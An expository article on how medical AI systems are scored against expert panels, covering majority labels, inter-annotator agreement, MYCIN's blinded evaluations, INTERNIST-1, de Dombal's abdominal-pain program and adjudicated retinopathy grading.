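"Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority label. On 100 questions that split the panel 60 to 40, an expert should score about 60% and someone guessing at random about 50%, each give or take 5 points, so 100 questions may be too few to tell them apart. If 90% of the panel backs each label, the expert should score about 90% and the guesser still about 50%. The expert's chance of scoring at least 80% rises from about 1 in 60,000 to 99%. A low score may therefore mean only that experts disagree about the questions, and a tie between a machine and an expert may mean that nobody could have done much better than guessing.

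Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. A panel of five radiologists had independently recorded whether each X-ray showed any of nine findings, and their majority label served as the reference standard. Three other radiologists and four general-purpose AI models, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, answered the same questions. The three radiologists' accuracy was about 0.95 where all five on the panel agreed and 0.63 where the panel split three to two, close to the predicted 0.60.

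The result for "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, shows how disputed cases can make a machine look better than it is. The table gives accuracy and F1, a common score that combines the share of labelled positives a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive calls that match the label. F1 does not count correct negative calls.

| Panel vote | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3 F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 accuracy |
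|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gemini 3 scores 22 F1 points below the radiologists on the clear cases but three points above them on the most disputed ones. The other three models also beat the radiologists on the most disputed cases, by one or two points. A researcher who tested only on disputed X-rays could therefore report that AI outperforms radiologists at a task where it is plainly worse.

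However, the models' lead on disputed cases is fragile. All four still trail on accuracy, and there are only 50 X-rays. The majority label was positive for 58% of them, so a model that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.58. Gemini 2.5, the oldest of the four models, has the same scores. The lead may therefore reflect a tendency to answer yes more than skill with difficult images.

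Differences between models were also harder to see on disputed cases. Gemini 2.5 looked slightly better than Gemini 3 on three-to-two votes and clearly worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues present Gemini 3's detection of enlarged hearts as a weakness that the overall average concealed. Its F1 was 0.66 across all X-rays, against the radiologists' 0.68, but 0.35 against their 0.70 on unanimous cases. Only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays were positive, though, so this is weak evidence for such a large gap.

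### Does an expert follow the panel's votes?

The model's main assumption is that an outside expert sides with the majority as often as the panel members did. The three radiologists fitted this well on average but less well on particular findings. Where the panel voted four to one, the model predicts 80% accuracy, but the radiologists reached 90% on support devices and only 73% on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. One explanation is that the lone dissenter on support devices had missed a tube that most radiologists would notice, while the same four-to-one vote on atelectasis reflected a difference in judgement.

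Small panels also make experts look more alike than they are, because each member's own vote helps form the majority. The three-expert panel is unanimous on 52% of questions and splits two to one on the rest. The coin-toss model predicts that another expert will score 100% on the unanimous questions and 67% on the split ones, or 84% overall. A panel member scores 84%, as does the machine that copied member A. A fourth expert of equal skill would score 79% and 68% respectively, or 73.8% overall. The bias shrinks as panels grow, and Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that vote shares become more reliable with more votes. Their other medical test, on about 200,000 mammograms, can't check the assumption. No doctor outside the panel had read those images, so the researchers simulated one by drawing at random from the panel's own labels, which guarantees a match with the prediction.

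The model also treats each answer as an independent coin toss. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, object to treating all disagreement between labellers as noise, and distinguish ambiguous items and differing interpretations from simple mistakes. The Glasgow intensive care consultants each seemed to follow consistent rules, but the rules differed between consultants. A doctor whose rule differs from the panel's will repeatedly be in the minority on the same kinds of patients, and adding more such patients to the test will not average that out.

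At a 60% vote share, a typical expert's expected accuracy is 60%, but a better expert's may differ. Elangovan and colleagues therefore overstate the point when they write that it is 60% for humans and machines alike. On the questions that split the three-member panel, a flawless machine would match the majority label 80% of the time, a fourth expert 68% and a guesser 50%. On unanimous questions, the figures are 98%, 79% and 50%. The differences are smaller on the split questions, but a large enough test would still detect them.

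They recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement and giving most weight to cases on which the panel agreed. This is a good way to expose a weak system, and it would have revealed the models' trouble with support devices. It is less useful for finding a system that surpasses the experts, because a system that is right when all five experts are wrong is marked wrong.

### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

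Many researchers assume that a machine can't agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched research on language processing for the source of this belief. They found prominent papers that asserted it but none that cited evidence for it, and a professional search service found no evidence either. They also found 20 systems, described in six papers, that had scored higher than the agreement between human labellers. Some extracted facts from clinical notes.

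In the three-expert example, any two experts agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a flawless machine agrees with each of them on 80%. The machine's agreement is higher because it differs from an expert only when that expert is wrong, while two experts differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulated labellers to test whether a model can agree with labellers more than they agree with each other, in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Each case had a number, *x*, and each of two labellers said yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The labellers split 1,000 training cases between them, and a simple statistical model learned from their answers. On 100 new cases, averaged over 100 runs, the labellers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16 and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The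 model's kappa was higher because it always chose the likelier answer. If each labeller says yes to a case 70% of the time, the two agree on it 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a model that always says yes agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

Richie and colleagues then made the task harder. They gave the labellers different thresholds for saying yes, varied how consistent they were, hid part of the evidence from the model, and sometimes made its answers random too. In 46 of 54 combinations, the model still agreed with the labellers more than they agreed with each other. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each labeller than the labellers were to each other. In the other eight combinations, the model lacked evidence that the labellers had used. An AI that reads only a chart may be in that position when it is compared with doctors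 who examined the patient.

These results refute the ceiling as a general rule, but a machine that beats it is not necessarily better than the experts. The labellers' tendencies are the only standard in the simulation, so the model's success means only that it predicts labellers better than they predict each other. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) argues that a classifier that outscores a realistic simulation of a human may just be learning noise in the dataset. Its example is a dataset of controversial topics, on which the best published system already performed about as well as a simulated human could. Elangovan and colleagues reply to Richie and colleagues that chance could explain some of the machines' higher scores, since scores on 100 contentious cases vary widely. Chance can mislead in any single small test, but it does not explain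 an average lead over 100 simulated runs.

When a panel of experts writes the labels, a machine that is always correct can't score above the panel's accuracy (89.6% for the three experts and 94.2% for five of the same quality), while one that imitates the panel can reach 100%. Adding raters makes the reference more stable. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to pedestrians, estimates that the highest correlation any model could reach with the human ratings rises from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. But more raters bring the average closer to what people typically think, which in medicine may differ from what is best for the patient.

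*Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) treats the two limits separately for recordings of brain activity. Where one team had labelled all the recordings, the paper notes that a model can learn to replicate that team's labels, so the usual level of agreement between experts doesn't limit its score. For a larger collection labelled from clinical reports, the paper expected a ceiling near the 82% to 88% agreement reported in earlier studies, and its models came close to the top of that range. It proposes that future datasets include judgements from a wider range of experts on each recording, or data on patient outcomes.

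## Blinded expert ratings of MYCIN and other expert systems

Researchers can show experts a piece of advice without revealing who gave it and ask whether they would accept it, rather than counting how often a machine matches a panel's answers. The Stanford team that built MYCIN adopted this method in the 1970s, after two unblinded evaluations produced an approval rate they did not know how to interpret.

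### What MYCIN was

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge collected from human specialists. A doctor answered its questions about a patient, and it used if-then rules to work out which organisms might be causing the infection. It then recommended drugs to cover the likely ones, allowing for allergies and adjusting the dose for weight and kidney function. It first handled bloodstream infections, and the team later added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN could also work with missing facts. One test patient had purple spots on the skin, an important clue to meningococcal meningitis. According to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), the program would have treated for that disease even if the doctor had overlooked the spots, because the patient's age and spinal fluid were enough to suggest it. MYCIN was never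 used in routine clinical care, so the evidence about its advice comes mostly from written cases.

### Two evaluations without blinding

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bloodstream infection through MYCIN. The doctors on the project were increasingly impressed but worried that anecdotes would not convince anyone else. Edward Shortliffe, whose 1974 dissertation describes the first formal evaluation, asked five infectious disease faculty members and fellows at Stanford to judge the program's advice on 15 patients. Each evaluator ran one case through the program to see how it worked, then read printouts of the other 14. The printouts included questions about each stage of the reasoning, such as whether the patient needed treatment and which organisms mattered. The evaluators approved of just under 75% of the advice.

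The team could not tell whether this was a good result. They wanted a majority of experts to approve of the advice in at least 90% of cases before any clinic used the program, but nobody had given a human specialist the same test. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the evaluators also complained that a printout gave them no feel for the patient, and that they seemed to judge a computer more strictly than they would judge a human consultant.

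For a second study, the team recruited ten evaluators, half from outside Stanford, and paid them a small fee. Instead of printouts, the evaluators received copies of the patients' charts up to the time of the treatment decision. The team had refined the program considerably since the first study, but overall approval was again about 75%. The evaluators still knew they were judging a computer. One objected that the program could not assess how sick a patient was, which a doctor would have to see in person. Some evaluators took more than a year to return their forms.

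After getting 75% twice, the team wondered whether that was close to the highest score anyone could get from experts who disagree among themselves. To find out, they needed evaluators to rate human advice in the same test, without knowing whose advice they were rating.

### The meningitis study

For the third study, a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten patients with meningitis from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. To get difficult and varied cases, the team required one to three viral cases and at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case. In six of the ten, a smear of the spinal fluid had shown no organism, so a doctor would have had to choose drugs from the clinical picture alone.

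The team ran a detailed summary of each case through MYCIN without altering the program. They gave the same summaries to eight people at Stanford who had no part in the project: five infectious disease faculty members, an infectious disease fellow, a resident (a doctor still in general training) and a medical student. These eight could consult any book and take as long as they liked, which made the test fairer than those some recent studies have given doctors. Each patient therefore had ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, eight from the Stanford group and the treatment the county hospital had actually given.

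Eight infectious disease specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. For each patient they received the summary and the ten prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A list of drugs and doses gives away little about its author, so the blinding probably worked. The evaluators wrote down their own treatment for each patient and then sorted each prescription into one of three categories:

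- **Equivalent:** the same as the evaluator's own treatment or interchangeable with it, such as nafcillin instead of oxacillin.
- **Acceptable alternative:** different from the evaluator's own treatment but still acceptable, such as ampicillin instead of penicillin in one case.
- **Not acceptable:** wrong or inappropriate, such as two ordinary antibiotics for a patient who the evaluator thought had tuberculosis.

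Eight evaluators each judged the treatments that ten prescribers chose for the same ten patients, which gave 800 judgements. The table counts the first two categories together as acceptable. Its last column gives the number of patients whose treatment would not have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Share | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
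|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The human scores provided the comparison that the earlier studies had lacked. Most evaluators accepted MYCIN's treatment in 70% of cases, close to the 75% that had disappointed the team, but they accepted the five specialists' treatments in only 30% to 50%. None of the doctors in the study reached the original target of 90%. MYCIN's approval rate did not rise when evaluators no longer knew that it was a computer, so there is no sign that prejudice had lowered its earlier ratings. However, the disease, the cases and most of the judges had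 also changed, and any of these changes could have hidden such an effect.

The ratings mostly rise with training, from 30% for the student to 45% for the resident and 60% for the fellow. This is some evidence that the evaluators could recognise better treatment, or at least treatment closer to what specialists are taught. The exception is the fifth faculty member, who scored slightly below the resident.

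### Did MYCIN beat the specialists?

Yu and colleagues write that MYCIN received a higher rating than any of the nine human prescribers. It did receive the most acceptable ratings, but it tied with the county hospital's doctors on the number of cases in which most evaluators found the prescription acceptable, at seven each. MYCIN's share of acceptable ratings was 9.5 percentage points above the five specialists' average. It received two more acceptable ratings out of 80 than the best specialist, so they would have tied if evaluators had rejected one more of MYCIN's prescriptions and accepted one more of that specialist's.

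The study's significance test does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Yu and colleagues used an F test, which checks whether the differences among several groups are larger than chance would likely produce. The result (F = 3.29, with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, p < 0.01) makes it unlikely that the ten prescribers' ratings differed only by chance. But the ten include a medical student who scored far below everyone else and who alone accounts for just over half of the spread in scores, measured by squared distances from the average.

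Yu and colleagues used Tukey's range test, the usual way to find out which pairs differ, but they give no result for MYCIN against any specialist. A rough calculation from the F statistic and the table suggests that two prescribers would have to be about 22 ratings apart, out of 80, to differ significantly at the 5% level. MYCIN was 28 ratings ahead of the student, 18 ahead of the lowest-rated specialist and 2 ahead of the highest. A single comparison between MYCIN and the average of the five specialists, which is a more favourable test for MYCIN, gives a p-value of about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 percentage points worse than the specialists to 23 points better.

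Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it appears to leave out the variation that comes from which patients were chosen. The 70 degrees of freedom match 80 scores, one for each pairing of a prescriber with an evaluator, minus ten for the prescribers' averages. This suggests that the test treated the eight evaluators as the sample and the ten patients as fixed. (With the patients as the sample, there would have been 100 scores and 90 degrees of freedom.) A significant result then suggests that eight other specialists would also see differences between the prescribers on these ten patients. It gives much less reason to expect the same ranking on ten other patients, which is what a hospital considering the program would care about.

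A rough calculation with patients as the unit of analysis shows how little can be concluded from ten cases. Most evaluators accepted MYCIN's treatment in seven cases, compared with five for each of the most successful specialists. Suppose MYCIN's seven included all five of one specialist's. The two would then differ in only two cases, both in MYCIN's favour. If neither was really better, two such cases would both favour MYCIN one time in four.

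Yu and colleagues call the small number of cases the study's main limitation, but say it was a practical necessity because each evaluator had to work through ten complex cases and rate 100 prescriptions. They also say that tests on several hundred other cases confirmed the program's competence. Those tests may well have shown that its advice was sensible, but the blinded comparison with specialists covers only these ten patients. They conclude that MYCIN's choice of drugs "compares favorably with" that of the Stanford specialists. The data are consistent with this conclusion, but also with the program being slightly worse.

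### Ratings and the organism later found

The last column of the table uses a standard that does not depend on the evaluators. Five of the ten prescribers tied for first place by covering the organism in all ten cases: MYCIN, three of the specialists, and the county hospital's doctors.

Most of the differences in this column come from one patient. Five of the seven misses were in a case of tuberculous meningitis, where the prescribers chose drugs that do not work against tuberculosis or gave none. Since each prescriber treated each patient only once, these misses must come from the five prescribers who had any: two specialists, the fellow, the resident and the student. The other two misses, in a meningococcal and a fungal case, must both be the student's. So on this standard MYCIN beat the two top-rated specialists because it identified tuberculosis as a possible cause in one patient and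 they did not. The patient had had headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission, which was a subtle clue to the disease. Yu and colleagues argue that a program has an advantage in such cases because it does not forget rare diseases. This is plausible, and it matters for the patient, but one case is not enough to measure the advantage.

The two standards rank the specialists in nearly opposite ways. The two highest-rated specialists each missed an organism, while the three lowest-rated ones missed none, including the one whose treatments the evaluators accepted only 42.5% of the time. With one miss each this may well be chance. But the standards can also conflict over a single prescription, as they did in the three cases where MYCIN failed to win over most evaluators. In all three it had prescribed penicillin alone:

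- For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, four evaluators also chose penicillin. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rejected MYCIN's treatment.
- For a patient with group B streptococcus, most evaluators chose ampicillin and gentamicin.
- For a patient with listeria, most evaluators used combinations of two drugs.

Penicillin covered the organism in all three patients, but the evaluators who rejected it were not necessarily wrong. A second drug protects the patient if a different organism is causing the infection, but it also has side effects. As with the blood thinner, doctors who agree on every risk can still disagree about whether the drug is worth giving.

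Covering the organism is also too easy a test by itself, because a doctor who gave every patient several broad-spectrum antibiotics would score nearly perfectly. The county hospital's doctors came close to doing this. They prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN matched their coverage with a narrower choice of drugs. Yu and colleagues count this in MYCIN's favour, but note that doctors can stop unnecessary drugs once they know the organism.

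### How often the evaluators agreed

*The Problem of Evaluation* reports a 1979 reanalysis of the ratings by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group. On average, any two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time. Letsinger also counted how often the eight evaluators, all leading specialists, failed to reach a clear verdict. He called a prescription undecided if three to five of them accepted it, since neither side then had two-thirds of the votes. Of the 100 prescriptions, one for each pairing of a prescriber with a patient, 53 were undecided. About 70 would have been undecided if the evaluators had voted at random, accepting prescriptions at their average rate.

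The team did not publish a kappa, but the table makes it possible to calculate one. The ten scores add up to 428 acceptable ratings out of 800, or 53.5%. If every evaluator accepted prescriptions at that rate, two of them would agree by chance in 0.535² + 0.465² = 50.2% of cases, which gives

κ = (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.18

This is slightly higher than the 0.16 that follows from the average acceptance rate of 58.5% in Letsinger's reanalysis, and both values are close to chance. The 58.5% does not fit the published table and is probably a misprint for 53.5%.

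This much disagreement makes it harder to distinguish good prescribers from bad ones. If the evaluators had agreed only as often as they disagreed, every prescriber would have scored around 40 out of 80, no matter how good their treatment was. The actual scores ranged from 24 to 52, so the evaluators agreed enough to place the student last, but not enough to separate prescribers of similar skill with only ten patients.

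Letsinger looked for a pattern that would let the team correct for the disagreement. Agreement varied little between prescribers and only slightly more between cases, which suggests that a few odd prescribers or bad cases weren't responsible. Differences in strictness didn't explain the disagreement either, since pairs of evaluators who were similarly strict agreed no more often than other pairs (the rank correlation was 0.04). Strictness mattered just as little among HealthBench's physicians. The MYCIN evaluators also didn't divide into rival schools of thought. Two small clusters agreed among themselves more than average, but one evaluator agreed with the members of both.

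Letsinger also counted 37 judgements out of 800 that contradicted another judgement by the same evaluator. In 15 of them, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to his own, and in 22 an evaluator gave different verdicts on the same treatment from different prescribers. Some of these may not have been slips, because the evaluators were supposed to judge only the choice of drugs but could also see the doses, and sometimes seem to have marked a prescription down for its dose. Still, 37 contradictions is nearly four per prescriber, more than MYCIN's lead of two over the best specialist.

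The study also contains less information than 800 judgements would suggest. Prescribers often recommended the same treatment, so each patient received an average of only 4.2 different recommendations. When two prescribers chose the same drugs, a consistent evaluator had to give them the same verdict, so only the cases where they chose differently could show which prescriber was better.

### The evaluators judged by one another

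The evaluators had written down their own treatments, so Letsinger could score those as well. If an evaluator's treatment matched one of the ten prescriptions, the other seven evaluators had in effect already judged it. Of the 80 treatments, 71 matched.

The evaluators' average score was 69.9%. Four of the eight scored higher than every prescriber, including MYCIN, and the other four scored between the prescribers originally ranked first and eighth. Whether MYCIN outperformed experts therefore depends on which specialists count as experts. It narrowly outscored all five Stanford faculty specialists, but it ranked somewhere in the middle of the specialists from elsewhere whom the team chose as its standard.

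The evaluators had some advantages, though. The form asked them to write down their own treatment before turning the page to the ten prescriptions, but nobody could enforce that order. Some may have looked first and been reminded of a possibility they would otherwise have missed, whereas the Stanford prescribers had no such list. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives this as a likely reason the evaluators did better, since three of the five Stanford specialists were qualified to be evaluators themselves. Leaving out the nine unmatched treatments probably helped the evaluators too, because colleagues are more likely to reject a treatment that none of the ten prescribers had thought of.

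In Letsinger's scores, the evaluators accepted one another's treatments about 70% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the prescribers' treatments. Much of the disagreement was therefore about treatments that none of the evaluators would have chosen, and about how far a colleague's treatment could differ from their own and still be acceptable. So asking experts whether a treatment is acceptable adds another judgement on which they differ.

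Blinding also could not prevent the evaluators from making the same errors as MYCIN, because its rules came largely from infectious disease specialists and the journals they read. If a program had recommended a better treatment than any specialist knew of, the evaluators would have had to recognize that it was better from a list of drugs, without an explanation.

### Chemotherapy advice from ONCOCIN

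The Stanford group went on to build ONCOCIN, a program that used MYCIN's methods to advise on cancer chemotherapy. In an evaluation published in 1985, experts again rated treatment advice without knowing whether it came from the program or a doctor. ONCOCIN worked from written treatment protocols, which specify the drugs, the doses and how to change them when blood counts fall. Experts can check much of this kind of advice against the protocol, so they have a clearer standard than MYCIN's evaluators had, though a protocol, like a guideline, will not suit every patient.

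### Programs tested against confirmed diagnoses

Developers of diagnostic programs could often check a program's answer against a later diagnosis instead of asking experts to judge it. In 1971 a team at the General Infirmary in Leeds, including the surgeon F. T. de Dombal, tested a program that calculated the probabilities of various causes of sudden abdominal pain. Over 11 months they entered the symptoms and signs of 304 patients, recorded by the registrar (a mid-level hospital doctor) who first saw each one. They withheld the program's answer from the doctors treating the patient and waited for the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation.

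The program's leading diagnosis was right in 279 cases (91.8%), while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%). A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and some features of the study worked against the program. The senior doctor often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted as failures ten cases that the program had no real chance of getting right. Eight patients had conditions outside its list, and the doctors could not agree on what to enter for the other two.

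This is much stronger evidence that a program outperformed doctors than anything in the MYCIN studies. The number of patients helps, but the main reason is that surgeons can check whether an appendix is inflamed, so the program could be shown to be right even if every doctor in the hospital was wrong. The team could also estimate what would have happened if surgeons had followed the program. It diagnosed appendicitis in six patients whose pain had no serious cause, so there would have been six needless operations, compared with the twenty-odd that took place. It also recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. The doctors had put off surgery for more than eight hours in six such cases, and the team calculated that following the program would have delayed none.

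Even so, the standard was weaker than it looks. In 149 of the 304 patients, the final diagnosis was "non-specific abdominal pain", which meant that nobody had found a cause requiring surgery. Some of these patients had an operation that revealed nothing, but others recovered without surgery. If one of them had a mild appendicitis that cleared up on its own, the study would have recorded the wrong diagnosis and counted a doctor who suspected appendicitis as wrong. The calculation about needless operations also works only because doctors broadly agreed on what to do once they knew the diagnosis. MYCIN's evaluators could still have disagreed about how many drugs to give, even if they had known which organism each patient had.

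A program can be more accurate than doctors without improving their work, for instance if they ignore it. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan, de Dombal and colleagues, 1986) addressed this by comparing doctors' diagnoses and decisions before and after eight centres installed a small computer system. The study involved more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The two periods were well matched in the kinds of cases and the rate at which they arrived, but without randomisation the study cannot fully separate the program's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

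INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to diagnose disease across all of internal medicine. Its profiles of more than 500 diseases had taken 15 person-years to compile. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested it on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each, an invited doctor discussed a case from Massachusetts General Hospital before a pathologist revealed the diagnosis. The program received only the information the discussant had. The cases had 43 major diagnoses in total, which pathologists had confirmed or, for some syndromes, everyone involved had accepted.

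| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct as the leading possibility | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The discussants found far more of the diagnoses than the program did, but the program and the hospital's own doctors performed similarly. The program made 29 errors and the doctors 28, counting missed and wrong diagnoses equally. If a wrong diagnosis counts twice as much as a missed one, the program does slightly better, with 40 error points to the doctors' 41. Even when pathology shows which diagnoses were right, ranking the program against the doctors requires a judgment about which kind of error matters more.

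The choice of cases also favoured the program. Miller and colleagues kept only 19 of 42 cases, excluding those with a major diagnosis missing from the program's database. They argue that including these cases would have been unfair, and that the missing diseases were no rarer or more complex than the rest. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of how well the program diagnoses diseases in its database, but they did not likewise exclude cases with diseases the doctors did not know. They concluded that the program was not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

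By the 1990s companies were selling diagnostic programs. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested four of them: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases involving real patients. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each case, and so did the group of experts. No program came first on every measure. A ranked list from experts is useful because a good doctor considers several possibilities before settling on one, and the final diagnosis does not show which others were worth considering. But a program gets no credit for a sensible diagnosis missing from the experts' list unless the experts look again and accept it.

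## Image-reading AI scored against expert panels

Programs that read medical images are easier to score than MYCIN was. The doctor and the program see the same image and choose from a short list of labels, so nobody has to decide whether an unusual prescription is acceptable. But in most studies, one or more doctors still have to decide which label is right by looking at the same image.

### Where the reference answer comes from

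The easiest way to get reference answers is to use a single reading that already exists. *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization* (2025), a Dutch study, took its answers from the hospital's own radiology reports, and a specialist independently checked a random tenth of the resulting labels. Researchers with several readers can take the majority label, ask a senior colleague to settle disagreements, or have the readers discuss each disputed image until they agree. Some combine these methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* (2026), three radiologists read dental X-rays separately, discussed those they disagreed on, and voted if they still disagreed. The study reports no measure of how often their separate readings agreed, on the grounds that the final answer was a consensus,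 although those readings would have made one easy to calculate.

The other option is to wait for better evidence, such as a biopsy, a more detailed scan or the patient's later history. This is uncommon in eye imaging. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers the evidence for 36 approved products that analyse eye images. Studies used 167 datasets to measure the products' diagnostic accuracy, and the graders usually saw the same image as the AI. Only a small subset relied on a routine eye examination or more extensive photography.

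| Graders per dataset | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17% |
| Two | 43 | 26% |
| Three or more | 41 | 25% |
| Not specified | 54 | 32% |

Ong and colleagues found studies that settled disagreements between graders by majority vote, discussion or a senior arbiter. They counted graders but not how often studies used each method. They also found single-grader studies that rechecked only the images on which the grader and the AI disagreed.

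### Majority vote and adjudication of retina images

The choice between voting and discussion can change the results. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested this at Google in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, using retinal photographs from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's small blood vessels that can lead to blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 images on a five-step scale from no disease to proliferative disease, the most severe grade. They then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

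Discussion changed the majority label on 113 images, or 6%, moving 97 to a more severe grade and 16 to a milder one. The changes were concentrated among diseased eyes. Of the 335 images that the specialists finally agreed showed some retinopathy, 80 had a majority label of healthy. Majority voting had also missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease, the study's main threshold.

Three general ophthalmologists and Google's algorithm graded the same images. The table shows how well each identified moderate or worse disease, judged against the adjudicated grades. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates and tables, so those for individual doctors are approximate.

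| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed (of 210) | False alarms (of about 1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist, before discussion | 74–82% | 99% | 38–54 | 11–14 |
| Majority of the specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% | 25 | 10 |
| Each ophthalmologist | 75–76% | 97.5–99.1% | 50–53 | 14–40 |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% | 34 | 31 |
| Algorithm | 97.1% | 92.3% | 6 | 123 |

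The algorithm found about 45 more cases than a typical ophthalmologist and raised roughly 80 to 110 more false alarms. Its developers had set it to be sensitive, which suits screening. Krause and colleagues concluded only that it was about as good as the individual doctors. The specialists had a slight advantage because they helped write the answers they were scored against. The algorithm also had a slight advantage over the ophthalmologists, because its developers had tuned it on 3,737 other images that retina specialists had adjudicated in the same way, and the ophthalmologists had no such practice.

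The choice of standard also affected how much the algorithm seemed to improve during development, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the algorithm scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen image without the disease.

| Version of the algorithm | AUC, majority label | AUC, adjudicated label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
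| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Both standards rank the three versions in the same order, but the gain from the last round of changes is about three times as large under the adjudicated labels (0.026) as under the majority labels (0.008). A team that used majority labels might have concluded that those changes were hardly worth making. (The journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives the starting AUC as 0.934.)

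For many images, the adjudicated grades were probably closer to the truth. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the adjudicated grade. In 69 of them the cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and in 39 it was disagreement over whether a mark was real or an artefact such as dust on the lens. Most doctors can see a bulge or a speck of dust once a colleague points it out. But 30 disagreements were about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, and 26 were about how extensive the damage was. The adjudicating specialists found grey areas in the official definitions, so they agreed on more precise ones among themselves. They later said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. Some of the ophthalmologists' "errors" may therefore have come from applying the ordinary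 definitions.

Discussion also revealed that specialists used different criteria for swelling near the centre of the retina. Some had referred patients with deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol set the limit at one. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.) A majority vote would have hidden this disagreement, and each result would have depended on how many of the three specialists used the wider limit.

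### Whether another panel would agree

If adjudication mostly corrects oversights, separate panels should reach similar answers, and for retinopathy they do. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* compared a baseline adjudication with the grades of four panels that used an online tool, and reported weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and it can make agreement look better than it is. In the Google study, the specialists' majority label had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with their adjudicated grades, even though the majority had labelled 80 of the 335 diseased images healthy.

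Results for chest X-rays were more mixed. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two panels of three radiologists check 1,100 X-rays for six findings, including fractures and fluid in the lungs. Using each panel's majority vote improved agreement on all six findings, but discussion improved it further on only some.

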